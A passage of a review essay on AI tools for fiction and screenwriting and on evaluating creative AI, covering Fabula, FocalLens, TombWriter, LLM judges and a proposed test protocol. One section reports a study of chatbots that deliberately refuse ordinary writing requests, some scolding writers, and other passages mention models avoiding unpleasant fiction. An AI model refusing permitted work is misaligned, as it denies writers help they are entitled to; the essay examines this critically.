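| Story plan: what happens | Ruth finds a letter about Nell's debt |
| Story plan: what the audience learns | Nell owes £11,400 |
| Story plan: how the audience feels | Worried for Nell, unsure about Ruth |
| Story plan: situation, place and time | Two grieving sisters, the kitchen, a Sunday afternoon |
| Beat plan: beat 1 | Ruth empties the drawer and reads the letter |
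| Beat plan: beat 2 | Nell asks about the glasses, and Ruth hides the letter |
| Script | "Do you want her glasses?" |

The plan also covers what each character shows others, what they hide, and a question that runs through the whole story, such as whether success matters more than authenticity.

Fabula has two views, named after George R. R. Martin's division of writers into architects, who plan everything first, and gardeners, who find out what happens as they write. The Architect view shows the plan beside the script. The Gardener view shows only the script and the writer's instructions. Changes carry over between levels unless the writer has turned this off. For example, if the writer has Ruth confront Nell in the script, Fabula revises the plan to match.

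The developers used personal contacts to recruit 42 people from theatre, film, television and universities, and paid them. Eighteen gave one-hour interviews about the design, and 25 tried the program in three-hour sessions (one person did both). The sessions allowed 90 minutes for an introduction and individual use, so most of the criticism is based on first impressions.

### From complaint to feature

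The most common practical complaint was that a small edit had large effects. A writer who wanted to give Ruth and Nell a brother might find that Fabula had rewritten the rest of the plot. The developers had intended something like this because they treated a story as one object whose parts must agree, but the writers treated it as a set of loosely connected experiments and wanted to try one without disturbing the others. Fabula now lets them lock any element of the plan so that later changes don't affect it, and add or delete elements one at a time.

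Locking solves only part of the problem, because some changes did not spread far enough. One playwright had a character imprisoned in scene 3 but found the character still free in scene 6. The developers left better handling of changes to the script itself for future work.

Writers also found the Architect view overwhelming. It showed three columns of plan and script at once, and a theatre director called it "very stressful". The program now builds the plan in stages, starting with the characters, and shows the full view only at the end.

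The third complaint changed the tool's purpose more. Several writers wanted comments on their own scripts rather than a script from Fabula. The developers made a chatbot that critiques a writer's draft and offers suggestions, reusing a list of questions about plot and character that they had written to score Fabula's stories automatically. Three newcomers tried it on the script of *Plan 9 from Outer Space*, and participants praised the chatbot for identifying the weakest character and suggesting ways to develop it. But many people consider this one of the worst films ever made, so finding a weak character in it is not a hard test.

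Smaller requests led to other changes:

| What writers said | What the developers added |
|---|---|
| They wanted to put a scene between two others | Buttons to insert and delete scenes |
| They did not know in advance how many scenes they needed | Suggested numbers of scenes and beats |
| They wanted to continue or revise an existing script | Uploading, with a plan worked out from the script |
| Plays kept turning into screenplays | A choice of film, play or novel format |
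| They missed talking to a chatbot | A chat panel beside the plan |
| Some saw little use for the pictures | Optional illustrations |

The chat panel reversed one of the developers' main ideas, which was to get away from chatbots. Most writers preferred Fabula to a plain chatbot, but some missed the freedom of conversation. In *Do Conversational Interfaces Limit Creativity?*, Sood, Llano and McCormack (2025) also got mixed results when they compared chat with a diagram of linked prompts. The diagram helped some users think through a planning task, but the study had only eight participants, half of whom did no creative writing.

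Developers did not always act on writers' requests at once. Dramatron's testers had already asked for feedback on existing material, but Fabula's developers at first left it out for lack of time or because it was too complex. *Fabula* cites favourable comments from two people in follow-up sessions but does not compare writers' ratings before and after the changes, so it is unclear how well the changes worked.

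### What remained unsolved

Writers praised Fabula's structure more than its sentences. One screenwriter would have been fairly happy to get its output as a first draft from a human colleague, but others called it "generic" or "corny". Requests for Brecht's style failed, and a request for Pinter's produced nothing. Another writer said the program did not understand irony or satire. Fabula was running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the developers have since replaced with newer models, so the prose may have improved.

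When writers left details of a character open, the program tended to fill them in with stereotypes. It made people white and middle class, and women timid or gentle. A comedian from Kazakhstan wanted a sassy older woman like those they knew from Central Asia, but the program kept making her bland. When the comedian asked for a Muslim character, it supplied a typical Muslim name and changed nothing else.

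Some writers thought the plan itself was Western. A professor of literature contrasted Aristotle's *Poetics*, which stresses cause and effect, with the *Nāṭya Shāstra*, an ancient Sanskrit treatise on drama that gives more weight to the emotions a plot produces. The developers had left Western examples out of the prompts and not imposed a fixed plot shape, but participants still warned that details from other cultures could merely decorate a Western story. They also found the writing "very filmic". The new format setting can lay out a page as a stage play, but it may not stop the model from writing scenes as a camera would show them.

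The developers' pursuit of consistency also caused difficulty because several experienced writers liked illogical turns, and some asked for an "absurdity dial". Fabula's automatic rater rewards stories without contradictions, so developers who use it to choose between versions of the program may remove the oddities these writers find useful. Beginners may be better off without such oddities, since they often need help making a plot coherent.

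In a survey of the 25 people in the writing sessions, self-described novices and those who had worked in film rated Fabula's support for creative work highest, and theatre makers rated it lowest. The groups were small, but the ratings fit the comments. Fabula prompts writers to say what the audience should feel in every scene, which is normal in commercial film. A Polish playwright and director objected that doing so is the opposite of "open form", in which a play leaves room for as many interpretations as possible.

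### A tool that analyses the text

Other researchers have tried to avoid bad AI prose by building tools that analyse stories instead of writing them. Alam, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *FocalLens*, built a program that shows from whose perspective each part of a story is told. It distinguishes internal perspective, which gives access to a character's thoughts and feelings ("Ruth felt a mix of anger and sorrow"), from external perspective, which reports only what an observer could see ("Ruth slid the letter back under the menus"). A language model labels every paragraph for each character, and the program draws the results as coloured streams along a timeline.

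Thirteen literary scholars used FocalLens and an existing tool, Story Ribbons, which shows characters moving between locations. They made more observations about perspective with FocalLens (38 against 9), but more about plot structure (22 against 12) and how characters interact (12 against 4) with Story Ribbons. People are likely to notice whatever a tool displays, and the scholars had just been given a short lesson on perspective, so the counts mainly show that the two tools suit different questions.

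The seven scholars who also wrote creatively then loaded their own drafts, and their responses are more useful evidence for writers. One wanted to check whether a story had stayed in close third person, as intended. Another thought the display could reveal a minor character who had no inner life. A nonfiction writer disagreed with the labels because the program seemed to treat "I" as a sign of internal perspective, which it often is not in memoir. Six of the 13 scholars questioned the accuracy of the AI labels or explanations in the two tools.

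### A tool that plans beat by beat

TombWriter generates prose only as a last step. The writer first creates cards for the premise, characters and scenes, and then builds each scene one beat at a time. For every beat, the writer can have the model generate what the characters would do, give it an outcome to reach, or write the beat by hand. For example, if a character named Ruth receives a letter, the writer could have the model generate her reaction, instruct it to make her hide the letter, or write that she hides it.

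Andersson and Elmqvist had five experienced writers use the program on their own stories for three days, then interviewed them. All five considered the stories their own. One said that "nobody says the hammer made the fence". But several said their voice disappeared once the program turned the beats into prose, and one felt in control "up until the last step". They mostly saw the program as a way to explore and outline a story before writing it themselves.

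This suggests that ownership and voice are separate, and that a tool can protect the first while losing the second. The evidence is limited because all five participants had used AI writing tools before, and one was reluctant to claim text that was so obviously machine-written. Still, it offers one explanation for why the playwrights rejected chatbots. Feeling that the creative effort is their own may not be enough for writers whose reputations depend on a distinctive voice.

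### Assistants that refuse

A more drastic idea is for the assistant to sometimes refuse ordinary requests, so that writers think about whether they need it. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 22 creative writers to bring three requests from their current work, one each for planning, drafting and reviewing. A chatbot answered each request normally and then refused it in six ways, so each writer read at least 18 refusals. A typical refusal explained why the request was unsuitable for AI and suggested three other activities, such as visiting a café to look for details of setting. Some refusals were humorous or romantic, and others accused the writer of laziness.

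Whether writers were willing to think again depended on their stage of work, their beliefs about writing and the role they wanted AI to play. One writer who was about to accept the chatbot's revisions decided to look for more material first. Another said that a refusal at the beginning, when ideas were unclear, could make people give up. A writer who already knew what to write found a refusal merely annoying. Writers who wanted a plain tool disliked being scolded, while a few found the challenge motivating.

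Qin and colleagues measured reactions to refusals but not what writers did next, so it is unknown whether refusals would lead anyone to write more or better. A writer with a deadline could also open another chatbot. Part of the chatbot's explanation for refusing was awkward because it said it lacked a human's ability to do something it had done a few minutes earlier.

### Principles for a writing assistant

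These trials were small, and most of the researchers were testing tools they had built. None compared one tool with and without a particular feature. Any principles drawn from them are provisional, but several have support from more than one group:

- Keep changes local, and point out conflicts instead of silently fixing them. Fabula's writers asked for the first. A study by Damien Masson and colleagues, which Andersson and Elmqvist cite, found that writers preferred tools that highlight inconsistencies to tools that rewrite the text.
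- Let writers start anywhere. Dramatron's testers disliked the compulsory log line, and Fabula's wanted to begin without knowing the number of scenes or to bring a half-finished script.
- Show the grounds for every comment. Scholars whom Alam and colleagues interviewed before building FocalLens said they would not trust its display without seeing the passages behind it, and 11 of the 13 later testers found the explanations helpful for judging the labels.
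- Reveal hidden instructions. Wordcraft's authors could not know why Sarah kept appearing, and some asked to see and edit the prompts.
- Set separate limits for fiction. Wordcraft's authors, the playwrights and Fabula's testers all ran into a model that avoided unpleasantness. Ippolito and colleagues argue that a safe partner for casual chat and a good partner for fiction have conflicting goals.
- Make refusals and other obstacles optional, since the same refusal helped one writer and annoyed another.

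A single randomness setting cannot give writers the control they need over surprise. Writers who used Wordcraft asked for control over randomness, and one preferred older, smaller models because their mistakes gave him ideas. TombWriter had such a control, but its users still complained that characters became stereotypes. One of them welcomed an unexpected insult from a sharp-tongued character but not a sudden fit of tears. A useful control would therefore let a writer keep a character's nature fixed while varying what the character does.

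The most widely supported principle is that tools should help with planning and feedback more than with finished sentences. But in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, people who wrote every sentence themselves still produced more similar stories, because they had taken ideas from the same model. A freestyle rapper who tried Fabula worried that it might lead a thousand people down the same path. The rapper also found most of the output inspiring, and attributed this to having put in so much original material first. A planning tool should probably prompt writers for their own characters and situations before it suggests any.

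### Whether consultation only improves a product writers oppose

A writer who thinks these tools should not exist has little reason to help improve one. *Fabula* acknowledges this problem and cites the term "participation washing" for projects that consult people only to refine a product. Its developers say they used the program to bring out conflicts with writers and did not expect to resolve them all.

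Fabula's developers deserve some credit for publishing harsh comments, including one playwright's view that it was "absolutely amazing" for anyone wanting sloppy content without paying for it. They also moved the program towards teaching and feedback because writers asked for that. But the changes they list add features, make them optional or rearrange them, and none removes the ability to generate a complete script. Participants could influence how features worked but had no vote on whether to release the program. People interviewed about a tool's design lack the leverage of the Writers Guild, which could strike when studios rejected its proposals on AI.

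Writers who object to AI altogether were also less likely to accept the invitation, so the 42 participants do not represent them. Those who took part had reasonable motives. Two said they were not interested in playing the victim and wanted a say in how the tools develop. A screenwriter who expects to encounter such software at work benefits from being able to lock a scene, whatever their opinion of the company that made the software.

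Redesigning a tool's interface cannot resolve some complaints, such as the use of writers' books to train models without their consent. Alam and colleagues report that nobody raised copyright, ownership or agency while using FocalLens, and suggest that using AI for analysis avoids the worries caused by using it for generation. That is plausible for ownership and agency, because FocalLens writes nothing. But its labels come from GPT-5.6, a general-purpose commercial model, so the question of training remains unresolved.

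Changing a tool's design also doesn't address the belief that writing should pass from one person to another. One of Fabula's testers, a professor who studies AI in theatre, said that people write for other humans to feel something, and found it odd to ask a model to do that. Design can't protect jobs either, because features that make scripts easier to plan and revise are as useful to a producer who wants to avoid hiring a writer as they are to the writer.

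Tool design can do a little to protect writing skills. Several of Fabula's testers feared that students would never learn to build a story if a program did it for them, and one playwright suggested letting teachers hide parts of the plan so that students had to work out a character's psychology themselves. Others thought that students should make that choice. But a student who finds the restricted version too slow can get a complete plot from an ordinary chatbot.

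## How creative AI should be evaluated

Developers who change a writing tool need some way to tell whether the change improved it. This is harder than it is for software that solves equations, because a story has no correct version to compare the output with.

### Why stories have no answer key

A developer can check a model's mathematics with a proof checker and its code by running it. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) points out that fiction has no equivalent test, because two authors can write different but equally good stories from the same prompt.

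Researchers have tried several automatic substitutes for human judgment. Some count the phrases an output shares with a reference answer, but an excellent story may share none. Others calculate a property of the text, such as how predictable it is. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared seven such scores with readers' ratings of 200 short stories, half written by people and half by AI. Most correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2, where 0 means no relation. The Creativity Index, one of the seven scores, had a correlation of only 0.07 with readers' ratings of creativity.

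Surprise is difficult to use as a measure of quality. Readers in Tutone and colleagues' study found less predictable stories slightly less effective, whereas Sui found that more surprising writing tended to score slightly higher for quality. Sui used stories by skilled writers, while Tutone and colleagues took their human stories from an online forum open to anyone. An unexpected word may be an inspired choice in a skilled writer's story but a mistake in a forum story, so a developer who simply rewarded surprise would encourage both.

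### The Torrance Test of Creative Writing

Another approach is to ask experts specific questions. Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, adapted the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which measure how people come up with ideas, to judge finished stories. Eight people who wrote, studied or taught creative writing suggested 126 measures, and the researchers grouped these into 14 yes-or-no tests:

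- Fluency (five tests): pacing, the balance of scene and summary, figurative language, an ending that feels earned, and coherence.
- Flexibility (three): convincing perspectives, including those of unlikeable characters; a balance of inner life and outward action; and turns that are both surprising and appropriate.
- Originality (three): a new idea, an absence of clichés, and an original form.
- Elaboration (three): a setting that convinces the senses, characters as complex as they need to be, and subtext.

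The researchers took 12 stories from The New Yorker and gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 a one-sentence summary of each, from which every model wrote a story of similar length to the original. Ten other experts then read the stories four at a time, without knowing where each came from, and gave a written reason for every yes-or-no answer. Three experts assessed each story.

The New Yorker stories passed 84.7 percent of the tests, or about 12 of the 14. Claude's passed 30 percent, GPT-4's 27.9 percent and GPT-3.5's 8.7 percent. On subtext, the New Yorker stories passed 88.9 percent of the time, and no model's stories passed more than 11.1 percent of the time.

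Those scores are out of date, because the models are several generations old and fine-tuned models have since beaten trained writers in blind comparisons of short passages. The comparison was also uneven, because the editors of a very selective magazine had already chosen the human stories. The method is still useful, though. The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests but much more closely on how many tests a story passed, so the total is more reliable than any one answer. Writers can also learn more from the written reasons than from a mark out of ten.

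The tests reflect particular literary preferences, as the researchers acknowledge. Their panel came mostly from literary fiction and may have favoured Western conventions. A play in Brecht's tradition that denies its audience a satisfying ending might fail the test for endings, and a skilful story in a strict mythic form might fail the test for original form.

### Language models as judges

Each expert assessment took about half an hour and cost $20, so researchers have tried to replace the experts with language models that score writing. In a 2023 attempt, the same three models answered the 14 questions but agreed with the experts only about as often as they would have by chance.

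Newer benchmarks show a judge two texts and check whether it picks the one that people preferred. Random guessing would be right half the time. The main results come from *LitBench*, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), *Beyond Correctness* (2025) and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Whose preferences | General models | Best specially trained judge |
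|---|---|---|---|
| *LitBench* | Reddit users' upvotes | Up to 73% | 78% |
| *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* | Mostly experts | 41–64% | 74% |
| *Beyond Correctness* | Trained annotators | 54% on average | 82% (English) |
| Chen and colleagues | A sample of the pairs in *Beyond Correctness* | 51–64% | Not tested |

The *LitBench* figures are the highest for general models, but upvotes reflect a particular kind of preference. The researchers read 50 pairs themselves and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke.

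Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained their judge on professional writers' edits to AI paragraphs, assuming that the edited versions were better. Nine experienced writers later agreed with its preferences 66 percent of the time. Much of its benchmark score may come from recognising AI prose. It was right 99.8 percent of the time in one set of pairs that each had a human and an AI text, but only 67.3 percent of the time when both texts were human. Pangram, an AI detector that does not measure quality, scored 65 percent on the whole benchmark, slightly more than any general model. A judge that relies on recognising AI prose will be little help once that prose no longer sounds different from human writing.

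General models can have the opposite bias. GPT-4o chose the human text in only 7.5 percent of the same mixed pairs. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* also gives an example of a model choosing its own paragraph over one by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

*Beyond Correctness* tried to isolate taste by removing texts with serious errors and matching pairs for length. General models then did little better than guessing. One specially trained judge that reasoned before deciding was right 81.8 percent of the time in English, and the paper concludes that such reasoning may be necessary. This is doubtful because two other judges of the same type scored only 57 and 63 percent, and in *LitBench* reasoning lowered a trained judge's accuracy from 78 to 72 percent. On scripts, the trained judges' accuracy ranged from 22 to 86 percent. Nearly all of those percentages are multiples of 1/23, which suggests the benchmark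 has only 23 pairs of English scripts.

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2 judged 53 percent of creative-writing pairs correctly and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 judged 59 percent correctly. With written criteria, GPT-5.2 rose to 57 percent and GLM-5.1 fell to 58. Both were recent models, but they did little better than the judges of 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

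Readers in Tutone and colleagues' study gave AI stories an average of 3.27 out of five for creativity and human stories 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An AI judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. A developer could not use this judge to choose between two models, because both would get full marks. Its ratings of how surprising the human stories were also had almost no relation to readers' ratings.

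Using several AI judges helps only to a point. In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), five models agreed fairly well on the quality and novelty of texts, but less well on the variety within a set. But models can also agree because they share a bias. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested marketing ideas, found that changing the judge often changed the ranking of the models. It recommends regular checks against human ratings and says that AI judges must not replace expert review.

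### Fabula's rater and what it would penalise

*Fabula* describes an automatic rater that Google DeepMind built to compare versions of its storytelling tool. The rater uses 63 one-sentence guidelines, which the developers took from writing manuals and the Torrance Test of Creative Writing. For each guideline, a Gemini model generates an argument for every possible rating from 1 to 5 before choosing one, and the program averages the chosen ratings. The developers checked the average against people's preferences between pairs of screenplays generated by the tool. The correlation was 0.72 for the original rater and 0.83 for an improved one.

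The result is good, but it suggests only that the rater can rank Fabula's own scripts, not that it can compare them with a screenwriter's. Fabula also plans its stories using ideas from the same books as the rater, by Robert McKee, John Yorke and Nick Lowe, so its scripts are judged by the same theory of what a story should be that was used to plan them.

According to one guideline, a story should have "a clear, identifiable climax". According to others, it should have no contradictions and should leave the audience much less uncertain by the end. These guidelines make sense for a thriller, but Samuel Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*, in which Godot never arrives, would do badly on all three.

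Suppose a strange but brilliant script gets 5 on 53 guidelines and 1 on the ten it deliberately breaks. A competent, conventional script gets 5 on 33 guidelines and 4 on the other 30 (invented scores):

strange script: (53 × 5 + 10 × 1) ÷ 63 = 4.37

conventional script: (33 × 5 + 30 × 4) ÷ 63 = 4.52

The rater scores the conventional script above the strange one. If a tool generated 20 drafts and showed the writer only the one with the highest score, it could filter out the oddities that several experienced writers wanted from Fabula.

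The problem is the average score, because it counts every broken rule as a loss. The guidelines do less harm when phrased as questions, such as whether the writer meant to leave the ending open. A developer who needs a score could also keep a few low-scoring drafts for people to read.

### How far readers agree

An automatic rater cannot match human taste perfectly, because people disagree with each other. The percentage of cases in which two judges agree overstates their agreement, since even two people who guess will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

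κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two judges decide whether each of 100 stories has an earned ending:

| | Judge B says yes | Judge B says no |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A says yes | 40 | 20 |
| Judge A says no | 10 | 30 |

The two judges agree on 70 of the 100 stories. Judge A says yes 60 percent of the time and Judge B 50 percent, so they would agree on 50 percent of the stories by chance (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). Kappa is therefore (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.4, which researchers usually call fair or moderate. If each judge said yes to 90 percent of the stories, chance agreement would be 82 percent, and judges who agreed on 82 percent would have a kappa of zero.

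Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon reported kappas for the experiment in which people and models imitated famous authors:

| | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted AI | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Style, prompted AI | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Style, fine-tuned AI | 0.54 | 0.26 |

If chance agreement were 50 percent, a kappa of 0.41 would mean that two experts agreed on about 70 percent of pairs, and a kappa of 0.08 would mean that two general readers agreed on 54 percent.

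Although the general readers agreed less with one another, there were 516 of them, so their average preference for fine-tuned AI is well established. That average is still a poor guide to what any one of them will like. The experts' closer agreement does not prove that they are right. Fein and colleagues note that creative writing programmes assign very similar reading, so graduates may agree partly because they learned the same taste.

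### Whose judgement should count

Who should judge AI's creative work depends on the decision being made. A romance publisher should ask people who buy romances, and a literary magazine should ask its editors. A tool that comments on drafts should be judged by whether the writer's next draft is better. Scripts need two groups of judges, because producers, directors and actors read them but audiences only see and hear the result.

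Researchers should report results for experts and general readers separately. If 70 percent of experts prefer one script and 70 percent of general readers prefer the other, an equally weighted average is a tie, which describes neither group.

Judges also need to know the tradition a writer is working in. A professor of creative writing told Fabula's developers that American readers expect more minimalism than South Asian ones, so an American expert might mark down a passage as purple prose when a reader in Delhi would enjoy it. Another interviewee said "someone from the culture itself" should do the evaluation.

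### What text scores leave out

A score for one text cannot measure variety, and scores for short texts are weak evidence of whether a long work is coherent. The stories in *LitBench* average only 550 words. A short excerpt isolates the voice and quality that a writer must sustain in a longer work, as Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon argue, but it cannot show whether the writer sustains them over the roughly 20,000 words of a feature film script.

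Judging only the script also misses effects on the writer, who may produce excellent work but feel no ownership of it, or become worse at writing without help. Only a test of the writer's later, unaided work could show whether a tool had harmed their skills.

The Creativity Support Index, which Erin Cherry and Celine Latulipe published in 2014, measures how well a tool supports creative work in the user's own opinion. Users rate two statements from 1 to 10 for each of six factors: collaboration, enjoyment, exploration, expressiveness, immersion, and whether the results were worth the effort. They then see the factors in all 15 possible pairs and choose the more important one each time. The score, out of 100, is:

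index = sum of (two ratings for a factor added together × times the user chose that factor) ÷ 3

Suppose two screenwriters give a tool identical ratings, with 18 out of 20 for exploration and 8 for results worth the effort:

| Factor | Ratings added | Times chosen, writer A | Times chosen, writer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Expressiveness | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| Results worth the effort | 8 | 3 | 5 |
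| Immersion | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Enjoyment | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Collaboration | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Index | | 70 | 61 |

The tool serves writer A, who mainly wants to explore ideas, better than writer B, who mainly wants usable pages. The index captures this difference, which makes it more informative than a satisfaction rating. It also lets a solo writer ignore collaboration. But it measures the writer's experience rather than the script, so a tool that is fun to use but produces poor scenes could still score well.

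### A protocol for testing a screenwriting assistant

If a company claims that its assistant helps screenwriters write better short films, the following test would check the claim and look for the most likely harms. The sample sizes and limits are suggestions, and the company should publish its own before anyone starts writing.

1. Recruit 60 screenwriters, half of them with professional credits, from several storytelling traditions.
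2. Ask each for three ideas for a 15-page script. A random draw assigns one idea to the assistant, one to a general chatbot and one to ordinary screenwriting software without AI, so that nobody can save the best idea for a favourite tool. The order is also random.
3. Put all the scripts in the same format. Professional script readers then compare the assistant's script with each of the same writer's other two, without knowing which tool the writer used. Three readers judge each pair.
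4. Have actors record 20 of the pairs that compare the assistant with no AI, for general viewers to judge.
5. Let a random half of the writers keep the assistant for six months while the others work without AI. Everyone writes one unaided scene before the trial and another at the end.

The comparison includes a general chatbot because most writers can already use one, so an assistant that is better than writing without help but no better than a chatbot is hardly worth buying.

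| Question | Measure | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Are the scripts better? | The majority choice of three professional readers | The assistant wins fewer than 39 of the 60 pairs against either alternative |
| Do audiences agree? | General viewers' choices between recordings | Most viewers prefer the scripts written without AI |
| Are the scripts as varied? | Shared names, situations and endings in random pairs by different writers | Scripts written with the assistant share clearly more than those written without AI |
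| Does a long script hold together? | Ten writers each draft one full-length script with the assistant and one without AI, and an editor lists contradictions and dropped characters | The assistant's drafts have more faults on average |
| Does it feel like the writer's own work? | Whether writers would put their name on the script, with the Creativity Support Index as background | More than a quarter would not |
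| Does it suit different traditions? | Readers from the writer's own tradition compare the scripts | In any tradition, most prefer the scripts written without AI |
| Do writers keep their skills? | Blind comparison of the unaided scenes from before and after | Writers who kept the assistant improve less than the others |

If the assistant made no difference, it would win 39 or more of 60 pairs less than 2 percent of the time. Such a strict limit could miss a small benefit. An assistant with a true win rate of 60 percent would fall short of 39 wins about three times in four, so a company that expects a modest improvement needs more writers in the test. A company that promises speed instead of quality would have to measure hours as well, and show that the scripts were no worse.

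The professional reading would be affordable. Three readers for each of the 120 pairs makes 360 readings. At an hour each and the $40 an hour that *Art or Artifice?* paid its experts, they would cost $14,400, though paying 60 screenwriters for three scripts would cost far more. The company could also run an automatic rater on the same pairs and calculate its kappa with the readers. If that were close to the readers' kappa with each other, the rater could help screen later versions of the same tool.

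The seven results should be reported separately, because a combined score could hide a loss of variety or skill behind a gain in quality. The skill result will be the least certain. With 30 writers in each group, only a large difference would be detectable, and six months is a short part of a screenwriter's career.
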